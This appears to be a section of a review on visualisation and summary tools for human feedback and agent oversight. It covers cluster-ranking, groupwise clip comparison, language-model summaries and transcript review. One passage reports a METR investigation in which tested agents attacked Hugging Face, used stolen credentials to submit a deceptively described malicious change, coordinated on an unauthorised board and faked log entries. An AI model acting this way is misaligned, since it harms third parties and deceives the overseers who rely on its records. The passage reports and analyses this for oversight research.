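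*DQNViz* (Wang, Gou and colleagues, 2019) showed 25,000 steps of the game Breakout as coloured sequences of actions and rewards. Analysts could search these for patterns, such as a paddle that keeps switching between left and right, and replay the matching video. They noticed that the random actions used for exploration sometimes freed the agent from a useless loop, but sometimes interrupted a deliberate move and made it lose a life. The researchers therefore wrote a rule that used the patterns to control when the agent acted randomly. Over 25,000 steps, the agent averaged 4,899 points with this rule and 503 random actions, compared with 4,199 points and 1,269 random actions at a fixed 5% rate. Lowering the fixed rate to 2% gave about as many random actions as the rule, but the score fell to 3,781, so the gain came from the timing of the random actions. In this case, looking at behaviour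 led to a better result, but experts had to turn what they saw into code.

DQNViz handles only movement along one line and a fixed list of actions. Metz, Bykovets and colleagues (2023) designed *VISITOR* for other kinds of agent as well. They place the states of several agents on one shared map and draw each game as a path through it. The map uses UMAP, a relative of t-SNE that they found better at showing both the overall layout and the local detail. One view merges similar states and bundles the paths, so that an analyst can see where two policies diverge.

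In the first round of the evaluation, six people with experience or training in machine learning often did not use the map because it was difficult to interpret and sometimes overwhelming. They navigated with the curve of rewards over time instead, but a human teacher usually has no such curve. Metz and colleagues then added simpler views, and four experts in a second round gave the one with bundled paths an average rating of 5.5 out of 7.

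### From a lasso to a reward model

Zhang, Carroll and colleagues (2022), in *Time-Efficient Reward Learning via Visually Assisted Cluster Ranking*, turned the map into a way to give feedback. Their system, CLRVis, shows the teacher single states as still images, not clips, and repeats the following loop:

1. The program collects 2,000 states from the agent's behaviour. In each episode the agent follows its current policy up to a randomly chosen moment and then acts at random, because the map otherwise contained too little variety and training sometimes got stuck.
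2. A neural network describes each image with 512 numbers. It has learned to give similar descriptions to two differently cropped versions of the same image. After the first round, the program adds numbers from inside the reward model, reduces everything to 50 dimensions with PCA and draws a t-SNE map with a perplexity of 30.
3. The teacher moves the mouse over the points to see the images, draws a loop around each cluster of states that seem to deserve a similar reward, and types in a ranking of the clusters.
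4. The program turns the ranking into pairwise comparisons. Every state in a higher cluster counts as better than every state in a lower one.
5. The reward model learns from these comparisons through the Bradley-Terry formula, and the agent trains on the new reward before the next round.

A single ranking of three clusters of ten states each produces 300 labels, because the clusters form three pairs and each pair gives 100 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues also tried asking for the average reward of each cluster, which people found difficult, and for comparisons of two clusters, which worked less well than rankings.

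Adding the reward model's numbers to the map is meant to make later rounds easier. When the task was to move a robot arm to a dot, states with similar true rewards were closer together after four and eight rounds than at the start. But the map then partly depends on the reward model, so if the model wrongly gives two kinds of state the same reward, the map may place them close together, and a teacher who circles both would confirm the mistake. The image descriptions reduce this risk somewhat because they tend to keep states that look different apart.

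### How much time the map saves

Zhang and colleagues tested CLRVis on three simulated bodies. Reacher, a robot arm, had to reach a fixed dot. HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, had to stand on its head, and Swimmer had to curl into a horseshoe. The researchers wrote a reward for each task to measure success, but hid it from the learning program. The baseline followed the method of Christiano and colleagues, but used comparisons between two single states instead of two clips.

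Swimmer learned its task quickly with either method. For the other two tasks, the researchers measured how long the baseline took to reach its best result and how long CLRVis took to match it.

| Task | Baseline at 3 seconds per answer | CLRVis | Baseline if each answer took 1 second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 3,345 seconds | 1,330 seconds | 1,115 seconds |
| HalfCheetah | 12,489 seconds | 1,800 seconds | 4,163 seconds |

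On the published figures, CLRVis was about 2.5 times as fast as the baseline for Reacher and 7 times as fast for HalfCheetah, where a teacher would need half an hour instead of three and a half hours. But Zhang and colleagues did not time the baseline. They assumed 3 seconds per answer, the lower end of the range that Christiano and colleagues reported for people comparing short clips. Choosing between two still images could well be quicker. At 1 second per answer (last column of the table), CLRVis would be slower than the baseline for Reacher and only 2.3 times as fast for HalfCheetah.

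Most of the teachers were programs. The simulated CLRVis teacher grouped points on the map, then used the hidden reward to choose clusters with evenly spaced average rewards and rank them by those averages. The researchers based its time per ranking on a few rounds that a person had done. They also ran CLRVis with real human feedback three times each on Reacher and Swimmer, and the results were about as good as with the simulated teacher or better. They did not do this for HalfCheetah, the task with the largest saving, because it would have taken too much of a person's time. Kompatscher and colleagues write that real users never evaluated the method, which overlooks the Reacher and Swimmer runs.

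Some choices favoured the baseline. Its simulated teacher never made a mistake, while the clusters in CLRVis contained some states that belonged elsewhere. The researchers also looked for the baseline's best settings in the long comparison. CLRVis probably saves time on tasks like HalfCheetah's headstand, but how much it saves depends heavily on an assumption the researchers could have tested with a few volunteers.

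Still images limit the system to tasks in which one frame shows how good the behaviour is. A teacher can see from a single image whether HalfCheetah is on its head, but not whether a robot in mid-air is doing a backflip or falling.

### A ring of clips

Kompatscher and colleagues' interface groups whole clips, so it can be used to teach movements. The left half of the screen shows the tree of behaviours bent into a ring. Each segment on the inside of the ring is one clip, and segments further out are groups, which get larger towards the edge. When the teacher clicks a group, all its clips appear on the right, next to those of a second group. The teacher can remove clips that don't fit or move them to the other group, and then says which group is closer to the desired behaviour.

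Curved lines cross the empty middle of the ring. Coloured lines connect clips the teacher has already compared, and the colours at their ends show which clip won. Grey lines mark suggested new comparisons on which an ensemble of three reward models disagrees. The researchers considered other layouts, but a ring leaves room for these lines without covering the segments a teacher needs to click.

The interface doesn't show the rewards the models predict. If a teacher saw that the models rated one group at 8 and another at 3, they might just agree, and the feedback would repeat what the models had already learned. A grey line draws attention to a comparison without suggesting the answer. The layout doesn't reveal the predictions either, because it depends only on the robot's movements. In CLRVis, by contrast, predicted reward partly determines where each state appears.

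Teachers can ignore the suggestions and look for comparisons themselves. In Kompatscher and colleagues' example of a robot learning to walk, early clips mostly show it falling, so the obvious judgement is that standing is better than lying on the ground. A robot trained only on that judgement will learn to stand still. The teacher also needs to find less obvious pairs, such as one in which crawling forward beats lying still. Earlier experiments by Bernard and colleagues suggest that people who use a picture of the data to choose what to label can do better than active learning if the picture separates the data well. People can be especially useful at the start, when a model has learned too little to choose good questions.

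The researchers used the interface to teach three movements for which no reward existed. HalfCheetah learned to stand up and sit from 601 preferences in about 35 minutes, and a two-legged walker learned to do the splits from 616 preferences in 40 minutes. Hopper, the one-legged robot that Christiano and colleagues had taught single backflips, learned a double backflip from 1,032 preferences in 34 minutes. The method can therefore work in expert hands, but nobody tried to teach the same movements with pairwise comparison, so these results don't show how much the interface helped.

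### Which groups to suggest

To find groups worth comparing, the program scores each candidate pair of groups, $g_1$ and $g_2$:

$$s_g(g_1, g_2) = \frac{v_{\text{inter}}}{r\, v_{\text{intra}} + \epsilon}, \qquad r = \frac{\max(|g_1|,|g_2|)}{\min(|g_1|,|g_2|)}$$

Here $v_{\text{inter}}$ is the reward models' average disagreement over all pairs with one clip from each group, and $v_{\text{intra}}$ is their average disagreement over pairs within the same group. The ratio $r$ penalises groups of unequal size, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero.

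Suppose one group has six clips and the other has four, and the average disagreement is 0.9 for pairs of clips from different groups and 0.2 for pairs from the same group. Then $r$ is 1.5 and the score is 0.9/(1.5 × 0.2) = 3. With the same averages, the score would be 4.5 for two groups of five and about 1.1 for groups of eight and two. The program therefore favours evenly sized groups when the models disagree about how the groups compare but mostly agree about the clips within each one.

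A high score doesn't guarantee much uncertainty, because the score is a ratio. Two equal groups with a disagreement of 0.01 between them and 0.001 within them would score about 10, although the models hardly disagree. Requiring a minimum disagreement between the groups would keep such pairs from reaching the top of the list.

### Six labels or twenty-four

A judgement about two groups has to become pairwise labels before the reward model can learn from it. For the groups of six and four clips, CLRVis would use all 24 pairs. Kompatscher and colleagues sample only as many pairs as the larger group has clips, here six, so that every clip appears at least once. When they used every pair, the agents often got stuck with mediocre behaviour.

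All 24 labels come from one decision, but the Bradley-Terry formula treats each as a separate answer, so a careless click on the wrong group counts as 24 mistakes. Sampling six pairs doesn't make the individual labels more accurate. If the teacher prefers the group of six but one of its clips is worse than all four in the other group, that clip makes 4 of the 24 labels wrong, or 1 of the 6 sampled labels, which is the same share. Sampling does reduce the weight of the whole judgement compared with others. If there are 24 labels for standing over lying and only three for walking over standing, training may concentrate on the first comparison and neglect the second.

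InstructGPT's designers handled a similar problem differently. The comparisons drawn from one labeller's ranking were so closely related that the reward model could overfit to them, so, as Shi describes, the designers kept them all but processed them together as one unit in each training step. A groupwise interface could do the same, or give each label less weight when one judgement produces many. Either way, the number of labels exaggerates how much information a teacher has given, which matters when comparing groupwise and pairwise feedback.

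### A simulated teacher who knows the true returns

Kompatscher and colleagues first compared pairwise and groupwise feedback using simulated teachers. They used six tasks, including Hopper, HalfCheetah and a car that has to climb a hill, and trained five agents for each combination of task and teacher. The pairwise teacher compared the two clips on which the reward models disagreed most. The groupwise teacher compared the groups with the highest score. The interactive teacher ignored the suggestions and chose groups by their true average returns, so that its comparisons were spread evenly from bad behaviour to good.

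The last column of this table comes from a second experiment, in which every teacher had the same limit on the number of labels they could give. Its scores are scaled so that the six tasks can be compared.

| Simulated teacher | Average number of labels | Agents' normalised reward | Score with equal numbers of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | 400 | baseline | 0.58 |
| Groupwise, suggestions only | 1,209 | 41.3% higher | 0.00 |
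| Interactive groupwise | 690 | 69.34% higher | 0.92 |

The 69.34% increase is statistically significant (p = 0.009), but the 41.3% increase is not (p = 0.107). The difference between the two groupwise teachers isn't significant either.

The interactive teacher could see the true average return of every group, while a person sees a ring of unmarked segments and has to open them to find out what they contain. Kompatscher and colleagues argue that this access represents what a human can perceive by exploring. A person who knows the goal can tell a walk from a fall, but may not find an even spread of examples or rank them as precisely. The result is therefore a better estimate of what well-chosen comparisons could achieve than of what a typical teacher would.

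The percentage also depends on where the normalised scale places its zero, which is arbitrary. If two methods score 0.50 and 0.85, the second is 70% higher. Adding 0.5 to both scores reduces the difference to 35% without changing anything about the agents. The original rewards are more concrete. Hopper's average rose from 1,221 with the pairwise teacher to 2,053 with the interactive one, and the walker's rose from 92 to 603. The car's rose by only about 1%.

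The experiment with equal numbers of labels supports the concern about related labels. When the groupwise teacher had only as many labels as the pairwise teacher, its agents did significantly worse (p = 0.035). Each of its labels helped less, and its earlier results depended on having three times as many. The interactive teacher still had the highest average, but its lead over the pairwise teacher was no longer significant (p = 0.078). This suggests that choosing varied comparisons matters at least as much as grouping them.

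Grouping can nonetheless reduce mistakes. Suppose one clip is better than another by 1 point, and the teacher's impression of each clip is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1. The teacher will choose the wrong clip 24% of the time. If the teacher instead compares four clips like the first with four like the second, and averages the impressions within each group, the error rate falls to 8%. The simulated groupwise teachers made slightly fewer mistakes than the pairwise one. A person gets this benefit only by watching several clips in each group, which takes time.

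### Ten experts and a hopping robot

Kompatscher and colleagues then tested the interface with ten people who had worked with reinforcement learning for at least a year. Each taught Hopper with both tools, and the researchers varied which tool came first. After half an hour of practice, participants gave feedback in seven three-minute rounds with each tool, and the models retrained between rounds. The robot was supposed to move to the right, with height as a tiebreaker. The researchers told participants using the groupwise tool to follow its suggestions two thirds of the time.

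| | Pairwise | Groupwise |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences given in 21 minutes | baseline | 86.7% more |
| Preferences that contradicted the true reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average reward of the trained robots | 648 | 1,043 |

Nine of the ten participants gave more preference labels with the groupwise tool, but one judgement with that tool can produce several labels. If someone gave 100 answers with the pairwise tool and 187 labels with the groupwise tool, and each group judgement produced four labels, they made only about 47 decisions with the groupwise tool. The reward model would have more to learn from, but not in proportion to the number of labels. It would also receive more wrong labels, about 20 instead of 13, even though the error rate was lower.

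The average reward was 60.9% higher with the groupwise tool, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Seven of the ten participants trained a better robot with it. If the tools were equally good, seven or more would do so by chance about 17% of the time. The four best robots all came from groupwise feedback, and the best earned more than 2,500, so a few very good sessions account for much of the higher average. FCAI's *Better AI models by incorporating user feedback into training*, a news item from a Finnish research centre, says the robots performed up to 60% better and mentions the small number of participants. The paper's abstract gives the agents' improvement as 69.34%, the figure from the simulation, without making clear that no people gave the feedback.

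Participants rated the groupwise tool more efficient and useful, but the pairwise tool easier to use. Many liked having an overview of the robot's behaviour and choosing what to compare. The person who trained the best robot still found pairwise comparison quick and "less cognitively demanding". Another participant preferred pairwise comparison because there were only three possible answers. Participants gave feedback with each tool for only 21 minutes, so the study can't show whether the extra effort of using the groupwise tool would make people slow or careless over several hours.

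All ten participants worked with reinforcement learning, and the researchers gave them an explicit rule for judging the robot. A doctor or game designer might know the desired behaviour much better but have much less idea why a reward model needs varied comparisons. Because the study let participants judge groups, see their earlier answers and choose their own comparisons, it's also unclear which of these changes helped. A version that let people browse the ring but compare only two clips at a time would separate the effect of exploring from that of grouping.

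### Room for about 200 clips

Kompatscher and colleagues recommend showing fewer than 200 behaviours in a round. On a ring with a radius of 10 centimetres, each of 200 clips gets a segment about 3 millimetres wide. With 2,000 clips, each segment would be less than a third of a millimetre wide, too narrow to click. CLRVis can display 2,000 points because the teacher draws a loop around a group instead of clicking each point, but each point is a still image that, unlike a clip, a person can check at a glance.

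The ring could show a sample of 200 clips from a large collection, or begin with a few large groups that open on request. Sampling might leave out the rare behaviour that most needs correcting, and large groups are more likely to mix good and bad clips. The researchers doubt that the design would work for extremely large behaviour spaces, such as the possible answers of a language model.

Even with fewer than 200 clips, the ring doesn't show what a group contains until the teacher opens it. Kompatscher and colleagues suggest displaying representative clips, and one participant asked for a preview next to the mouse. Previewing the most typical clip would help teachers find a group of falls faster, but they might then judge the group without watching the rest. If one of eight clips showed the robot recovering its balance, the preview would leave it out, and a teacher who relied on the preview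 would rate the recovery no better than a fall. Also showing the clip furthest from the typical one would help the teacher notice the recovery and remove it from the group.

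## Summaries written by language models

A preview clip shows one behaviour from a group, and the teacher has to guess whether the rest are similar. A sentence can describe the whole group, such as "the robot falls whenever it lands on its front foot". Until recently, a person had to watch the clips to write that sentence, but language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can now draft it from a log of what the agent did. They can also review agents that are themselves language models, whose runs are often too long for a person to read.

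### From logged moves to a paragraph

Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, describe a method for writing policy summaries. They tested it in MiniGrid, a set of small worlds made of square tiles. In one of these, Unlock, the agent has to find a key and open a door within 70 steps. The method works as follows:

1. The agent plays 50 episodes, each of which is one attempt at the task.
2. At every step, a captioner turns what the agent sees and does into words, such as "key two tiles ahead" and "move forward". In MiniGrid, the captioner was a program with fixed rules.
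3. The program logs both captions with the episode number, the step number and the reward so far.
4. It puts the whole log into a prompt, together with a description of the task and a list of things to look for, such as recurring patterns, inconsistencies and how far the agent can see.
5. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI language model, writes ten summaries from this prompt.
6. Another model converts each summary into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The program averages the ten lists and picks the summary that is fifth closest to the average.

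Admoni and colleagues chose the fifth summary because those nearest the average tended to be general, while those furthest from it tended to focus on particular situations. This step doesn't check whether a summary is true, so if all ten contain the same mistake, the one the program picks will too.

The method uses captions rather than Q-values, so a beginner agent's poor estimates can't distort the summary as they can with HIGHLIGHTS. However, the summary depends on what the captions include. If the captions for Pac-Man left out whether the ghosts were edible, the summary might describe him as erratic because he sometimes chased ghosts and sometimes fled from them. Long games are another difficulty because they produce so many captions. A competent agent in Unlock needs about 20 steps per episode, so 50 episodes produce about 1,000 captioned moves. Fifty Pac-Man games of 1,000 moves each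 would produce 50,000.

### What experts and viewers made of the text

Six graduate students who train reinforcement learning agents watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote their own summaries. The researchers split these into key points and checked which ones the language model had also made. On average, it had made 81% of them, counting a partial match as half. The students then judged the model's remaining points, and on average its summaries earned 82% of the possible credit for correctness.

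Admoni and colleagues conclude that the model invented very little. Their one example of an invention is GPT-4 Turbo's claim that an agent that had to find its way past walls "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles". Every expert who assessed this claim rejected it. Other rejected claims may have been true, since the model was given 50 episodes and the experts saw two minutes of video. For the same reason, the experts may have accepted plausible claims that a longer video would have refuted. They had also received nearly the same instructions as the model, which probably increased their agreement with it.

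In the user study, 192 people saw both a written summary and HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips of an agent in Unlock, and 75.5% thought the text was better for understanding the agent's behaviour. Participants then received three summaries, either all text or all clips, and for each one chose the matching agent from three 20-second videos. One agent headed efficiently for the key and the door, one could see only a three-by-three square of tiles, and one acted at random.

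Text and clips did not differ significantly on any of the three questions. The odds ratios were 0.58, 0.76 and 1.39, so neither did consistently better. The paper's abstract describes the written summaries as matching or surpassing the clips, but the lack of a significant difference doesn't prove the two are equally good. For the agent with limited sight, people who read the text were significantly more confident (p = 0.0008) without being significantly more accurate.

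Some participants liked the text because it gave reasons for the agent's behaviour. One had noticed the agent turning at odd moments and wrote, "The summary explains why." But GPT-4 Turbo had only a log of observations and actions and no access to the agent's network, so its reasons were guesses. Nobody tested them the way Atrey and colleagues tested similarly speculative interpretations of saliency maps.

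### Three problems in one summary

Admoni and colleagues print a full summary of the efficient agent, whose summary the experts rated most accurate. It reads well, but comparing it with the rest of the paper reveals three problems.

GPT-4 Turbo gave the number of episodes as 70, although the log contained 50. The number 70 appeared in the prompt as the maximum number of steps. The model also wrote that the agent seemed to have a limited range of vision and might do better with a larger one, but this agent could already see every tile in front of it.

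The third problem is that the summary gave no count of failures. It included the phrase "no evidence of the agent being stuck", but in a separate test of 500 episodes, the agent failed to open the door 7% of the time. At that rate, a log of 50 episodes would contain three or four failures on average, with about a 3% chance of containing none. A teacher looking for something to correct would want to see those failures first. Readers who doubt the figure of 70 can look it up, but nothing in the summary would prompt them to ask about failures.

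### More transcripts than anyone can read

A language-model agent is a language model that a program calls repeatedly. The program carries out the commands the model writes, for example in a web browser, and sends back the results. Developers often train the model for this work with reinforcement learning. The record of a run, called a transcript or trace, is already text, so it needs no captioner. But a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or parts of words), according to *Analyzing long agent transcripts*.

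Investigating agents' behaviour can require a lot of reading. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, investigated. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. METR had about 1,300 transcripts to examine, many of them millions of tokens long, and its three investigators spent six days at OpenAI.

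Even if every transcript had only a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, someone reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read each one and 65,000 hours, or more than 30 working years, to read all 1,300. The investigators therefore had other language-model agents do most of the reading.

### Searching and grouping traces

Docent, a tool by the research organisation Transluce, lets people search and group transcripts. Transluce's *Search and Clustering* describes the original workflow, in which the user writes a description of a behaviour and the tool finds matching runs and clusters them. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main workflow. The current version works from a plan with two kinds of step. Query steps select data, and reading steps have a language model answer a question about it. In an example from Transluce's *Analysis Plans*, one step checks each transcript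 for whether the agent tried to open files that don't exist, and another groups these failures by cause.

Transluce's *Introducing Analysis Plans* (2026) presents analysis plans as a way to make analysis verifiable, because the reviewer can inspect the inputs, prompt and output of every step. For example, if the final report lists missing files as the cause of 40% of failures, the reviewer might see from the plan that the query selected runs from only one task, which the percentage alone would not show.

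Transluce has published two examples of what such searches can find. *Introducing Docent* reports that some software packages were missing from a set of programming tasks called InterCode, and that adding them raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 68.6% to 78%. The other example, on a page hosted by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, concerns two OpenAI coding models. The newer model scored 6.5 percentage points lower on a test called Terminal-Bench. Transluce traced this to time-outs, which ended 49% of the newer model's runs and 29% of the older model's.

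A difference in time-outs doesn't by itself explain a difference in scores, since the runs that timed out might have failed anyway. Transluce advises users to compare failed and successful runs on the same task and check whether the problem they found accounts for the gap. The InterCode example is more convincing because the score rose after someone removed the suspected cause.

Both examples show that reading transcripts can be useful, but they measure the agents' scores and not the reviewers' work. To measure Docent's effect on reviewers, a study could hide known faults in a set of transcripts, give half the reviewers the tool and count the faults each group finds per hour.

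Other tools turn transcripts into data for statistics. Inspect Scout, from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), can run small programs called scanners over thousands of transcripts in parallel. One scanner looks for runs in which a model refused a task because of its safety rules, not because it was unable to do it.

### Rewinding a run

*Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, a tool for reviewers who want to test their ideas about why a run failed. The tool works with teams of agents that divide up a task and send each other messages.

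AGDebugger saves the state of the whole team before an agent handles a message, so the user can return to any message, rewrite it and let the agents continue from there. An overview beside the messages shows the run as a column of rectangles, one per message, coloured by sender, recipient or type. Each time the user rewinds, the tool adds a column and marks where the new run departs from the old one.

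In one test run, the agents had to find out how many times a certain baseball player batted in 1977. The planning agent told the browsing agent to identify the player and report the number. One participant changed the instruction so that the browsing agent would first sort the table and then read the number from the top row.

Six people with experience of language models looked for errors in two failed runs, using AGDebugger for one and a version without rewinding or the overview for the other. They described the errors equally well with both. With AGDebugger, they read for about 10 of their 15 minutes before changing anything, although the two runs were only about 6,400 and 7,200 words long, so the overview doesn't seem to have saved them much reading. Five of the six still preferred the full version, mainly because they could edit messages.

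Another eight people received a list of the errors and had 30 minutes to steer one run to the right answer. Two succeeded. Participants rated rewinding 4.9 out of 5. Epperson and colleagues report that experimenting helped participants understand why the agents failed, but did not test that understanding. This part of the study had no comparison group.

One successful rerun doesn't prove that an edit worked, because a language model can respond differently to the same prompt. Suppose a team of agents solves a task in 20% of reruns without an edit. Someone who tries five useless edits, with one rerun each, has a 67% chance of seeing at least one success. Repeating both the original and the edited run several times would help show whether the edit made a difference. Rewinding also can't undo some actions, such as sending an email.

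### Two answers, claim by claim

Many human teachers of language models have the simpler job of reading two answers to a question and choosing the more helpful one. This is still hard when the answers are long, because the teacher has to remember both and work out where they differ. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) breaks the answers into short claims and links the similar ones, which changes the step that Shi calls visual transformation.

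Suppose the question is how to get red wine out of a carpet. Answer A recommends blotting the stain and rinsing it with cold water. Answer B also recommends cold water and adds that carpets are often made of nylon. DxHF prepares the display in three steps:

1. GPT-4 splits each sentence into claims that contain one piece of information each, keeping to the original words as far as possible. Answer A becomes "Blot the stain" and "Rinse it with cold water".
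2. Another model scores each claim from 0 to 1 for its relevance to the question. The lower the score, the paler the text, so the claim about nylon would appear in light grey.
3. The program draws lines between similar claims in the two answers and labels each line with a keyword. The two claims about rinsing would share a line labelled "cold water".

The teacher can now see that blotting appears only in answer A. The original answers stay on the screen, and pointing at a claim highlights the passage it came from. Teachers can also hide the claims and read only the full text.

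In the main study, 160 people recruited online each made five comparisons with DxHF and five with ordinary side-by-side text. A choice counted as correct if it matched the preference recorded in a public dataset, so accuracy here means agreement with earlier annotators.

People chose correctly 66.3% of the time with DxHF and 61.6% with ordinary text (p = 0.029). The gain rose to 6.4 points when the researchers left out participants who were completely certain. But the study used only ten pairs of answers, so the gain might differ on other questions.

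DxHF slowed people by an average of 18 seconds per comparison. Shi and colleagues had hoped it would make judgements faster as well as more accurate. People probably spent part of the extra time learning an unfamiliar display.

An improvement of 4.7 points means one more correct choice in about 21 comparisons, which together take roughly six minutes longer. A team could also improve accuracy by taking the majority answer of three people instead of asking one. If each person is right 61.6% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority will be right 67.1% of the time. The two extra readings would take at least 20 seconds in total, since the researchers excluded anyone who averaged less than 10 seconds per answer. Most readings would take longer, and people often make the same mistakes, so DxHF looks like the more efficient use of people's time for questions like these.

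A smaller study with 36 people compared the full DxHF display with a version without the links and a version without the grey shading. Participants made 108 judgements with each version. Going by the published percentages, 72 were correct with the full display, 71 without the links and 68 without the shading. These differences are too small to show which feature helps, although participants rated the full version the most useful.

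Splitting a text can also change its meaning. If an answer recommends salt unless the carpet is wool, the claim "Use salt" leaves out the warning. One participant pointed out that with DxHF "you do not read the text as a whole". Shi and colleagues consider the display unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. They did not train a model on the participants' choices, so the effect of the extra accuracy on training is unknown.

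### Which words to mark as doubtful

The shading in DxHF shows relevance. A display can instead mark the words where a language model's uncertainty was high, so that a reader knows where to look for mistakes. The simplest measure of uncertainty is token probability. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and choosing one, and the display can colour the tokens that had a low probability.

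Token probability doesn't separate doubt about what is correct from freedom in how to express it. Suppose a model writing code gives the variable names "total" and "sum" a 50% chance each, and either would work. In the next line it writes "<" with a probability of 90%, but the correct symbol is "<=". A display based on token probability would colour the harmless name and leave the error unmarked.

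Another approach is to predict which tokens a person would edit and highlight those. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues compared this with highlighting low-probability tokens in a study of 30 programmers, *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023). Highlighting the likely edits led to faster work and more targeted changes, and participants preferred it. Highlighting low-probability tokens was no better than no highlighting.

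That favours predicted edits, at least for people correcting code. A teacher who only chooses between two answers might benefit less. A predictor trained on real edits will also tend to miss the errors people usually overlook, which are the ones readers most need help finding.

For longer texts, a tool can mark claims instead of words. Shi and colleagues describe RELIC, a system by Cheng and colleagues that splits an answer into claims and shows the model's confidence in each. It relies on self-consistency, checking whether the model gives the same information when it answers again, so a false claim that the model repeats every time will still look certain. Similarly, an ensemble shows no disagreement when all its members share a mistake. Such displays should also limit how much they mark. Shi and colleagues cite a study by Joshi and Vogel in which limiting the number of highlighted words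 improved reading performance.

### Looking for what a summary leaves out

METR's investigators found that the agents reading the transcripts for them both omitted and invented information. One agent missed a large amount of data when preparing an early chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

The reading agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent in the transcript. In one run, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave the change an innocent-sounding description. The reading agent's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had another agent review the case, and it suggested that the first account might have been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

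A second language model may not be an independent check. The reading agents all used GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also one of the models under investigation. METR found no sign that the model had lied, but could not rule this out.

The investigators found it hard to check the work by hand because the passages made little sense out of context and the agents had written well over a thousand pages of analysis. They believe a human researcher would have avoided most of the errors if given enough time, but could not have finished in the time available.

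Links from each claim to the raw record would make such checks faster. Docent shows the material behind each step, and Admoni and colleagues suggest attaching clips to every pattern in a written summary. Nobody seems to have published a controlled test of whether readers follow such links or catch more errors with them. A single link can't support a claim about what an agent usually does. If a summary describes an agent as always turning towards the nearest key, one clip of it doing so proves very little. The reader needs a count, such as 47 of 50 episodes, and links to the three exceptions.

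Links don't help a reviewer find omissions, because a missing claim has no link to follow. The reviewer has to start from the raw record, as METR did to check its data. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that produced each one. From this, it estimated that the agents in its transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity.

The same approach works for summaries, but rare omissions are hard to find. Suppose 20 of 1,000 runs contain cheating, and a scanner flags 30 runs, 15 of them correctly. A reviewer who reads all 30 will find the 15 false alarms but not the five cases the scanner missed. If the reviewer also reads 100 of the 970 unflagged runs at random, they have only a 42% chance of finding at least one missed case.

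A reviewer can do less reading by adding runs already known to contain cheating and counting how many the scanner flags. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, recommends building and validating review tools in repeated rounds. Researchers from both government institutes and METR have also published a joint guide, *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026).

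Even the raw record can be wrong. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents had successfully faked some entries, so the transcript showed a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small and easy to spot. A more careful fake would mislead a reviewer who followed a link to it, unless the reviewer also had a log the agent couldn't alter.

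## Testing whether a display saves time and improves judgement

Researchers often design displays for people without testing them on people. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, cite a survey in which Milani and colleagues found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement learning agents. Existing user studies measure very different things, and a paper can report success if people like a display, judge agents better with it or train a better agent with it.

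### Five results a display can have

| Result | What participants do | What a good result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People like the display | Rate it or choose between two displays | Whether they learned anything true from it |
| They choose the better agent | Compare agents of known quality | Whether they know what either agent does wrong |
| They predict its next action | Say what it will do in a new state | Whether they can tell if that action is a mistake |
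| They give accurate feedback | Rate or compare behaviour, while researchers mark the answers against a hidden score | Whether the answers teach the reward model anything new |
| They train a better agent | Give feedback until training ends | Which part of the process helped |

The results are ordered from easiest to obtain to most important for training, but people can reach a later one without the earlier ones. For example, the contractors who compared short Atari clips gave useful feedback without having to predict the agent, because they only judged what they saw.

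Success at one step doesn't guarantee success at the next. People tend to favour simple explanations, so relying too heavily on their ratings can reward persuasiveness, according to *XRL-Bench* (2024). Its tests need no participants and measure fidelity (how closely an explanation matches what the agent computes) and stability (whether the explanation stays much the same when the input barely changes). They can expose a false explanation, but they don't show whether people can use an accurate one.

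Judging which agent plays better and predicting what an agent will do are different abilities. A viewer who sees a ghost catch one of two Pac-Man players can correctly choose the other as the better player without knowing what either will do at the next junction. Similarly, a viewer who can predict that a player will turn left may still not know whether the turn is a mistake.

Feedback can also improve by one measure without producing a better agent. In an experiment from *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people to compare clips by a particular rule, then trained reward models that assumed the same rule. One rule was to prefer the clip with less regret, meaning the one that fell less far short of the best possible play. Teaching people this rule led to near-optimal agents more often than giving them no training. The other rule, to prefer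 the clip with the higher total reward, gave comparatively poor results. One plausible reason is that total reward ignores the position the agent is in when the clip ends. For example, Pac-Man earns nothing in an empty corridor whether he is walking towards a power pellet or away from one.

### Questions with a right answer

In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should measure whether an explanation changes what people can do, and use people's opinions as a supplement. Researchers could ask participants to predict the agent's next action, identify its overall goal or its goal for the next few moves, or describe a change to the situation that would make it act differently.

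Researchers can easily check whether a person has predicted an agent's next action, but the action is sometimes easy to guess, and it reveals little about a plan that takes hundreds of moves. To test whether people can identify an agent's overall goal, researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal. Short-term goals have no agreed definition, so researchers may have to label them by hand. Response time is easy to record alongside any of these questions, but Gyevnar and Towers call it very noisy.

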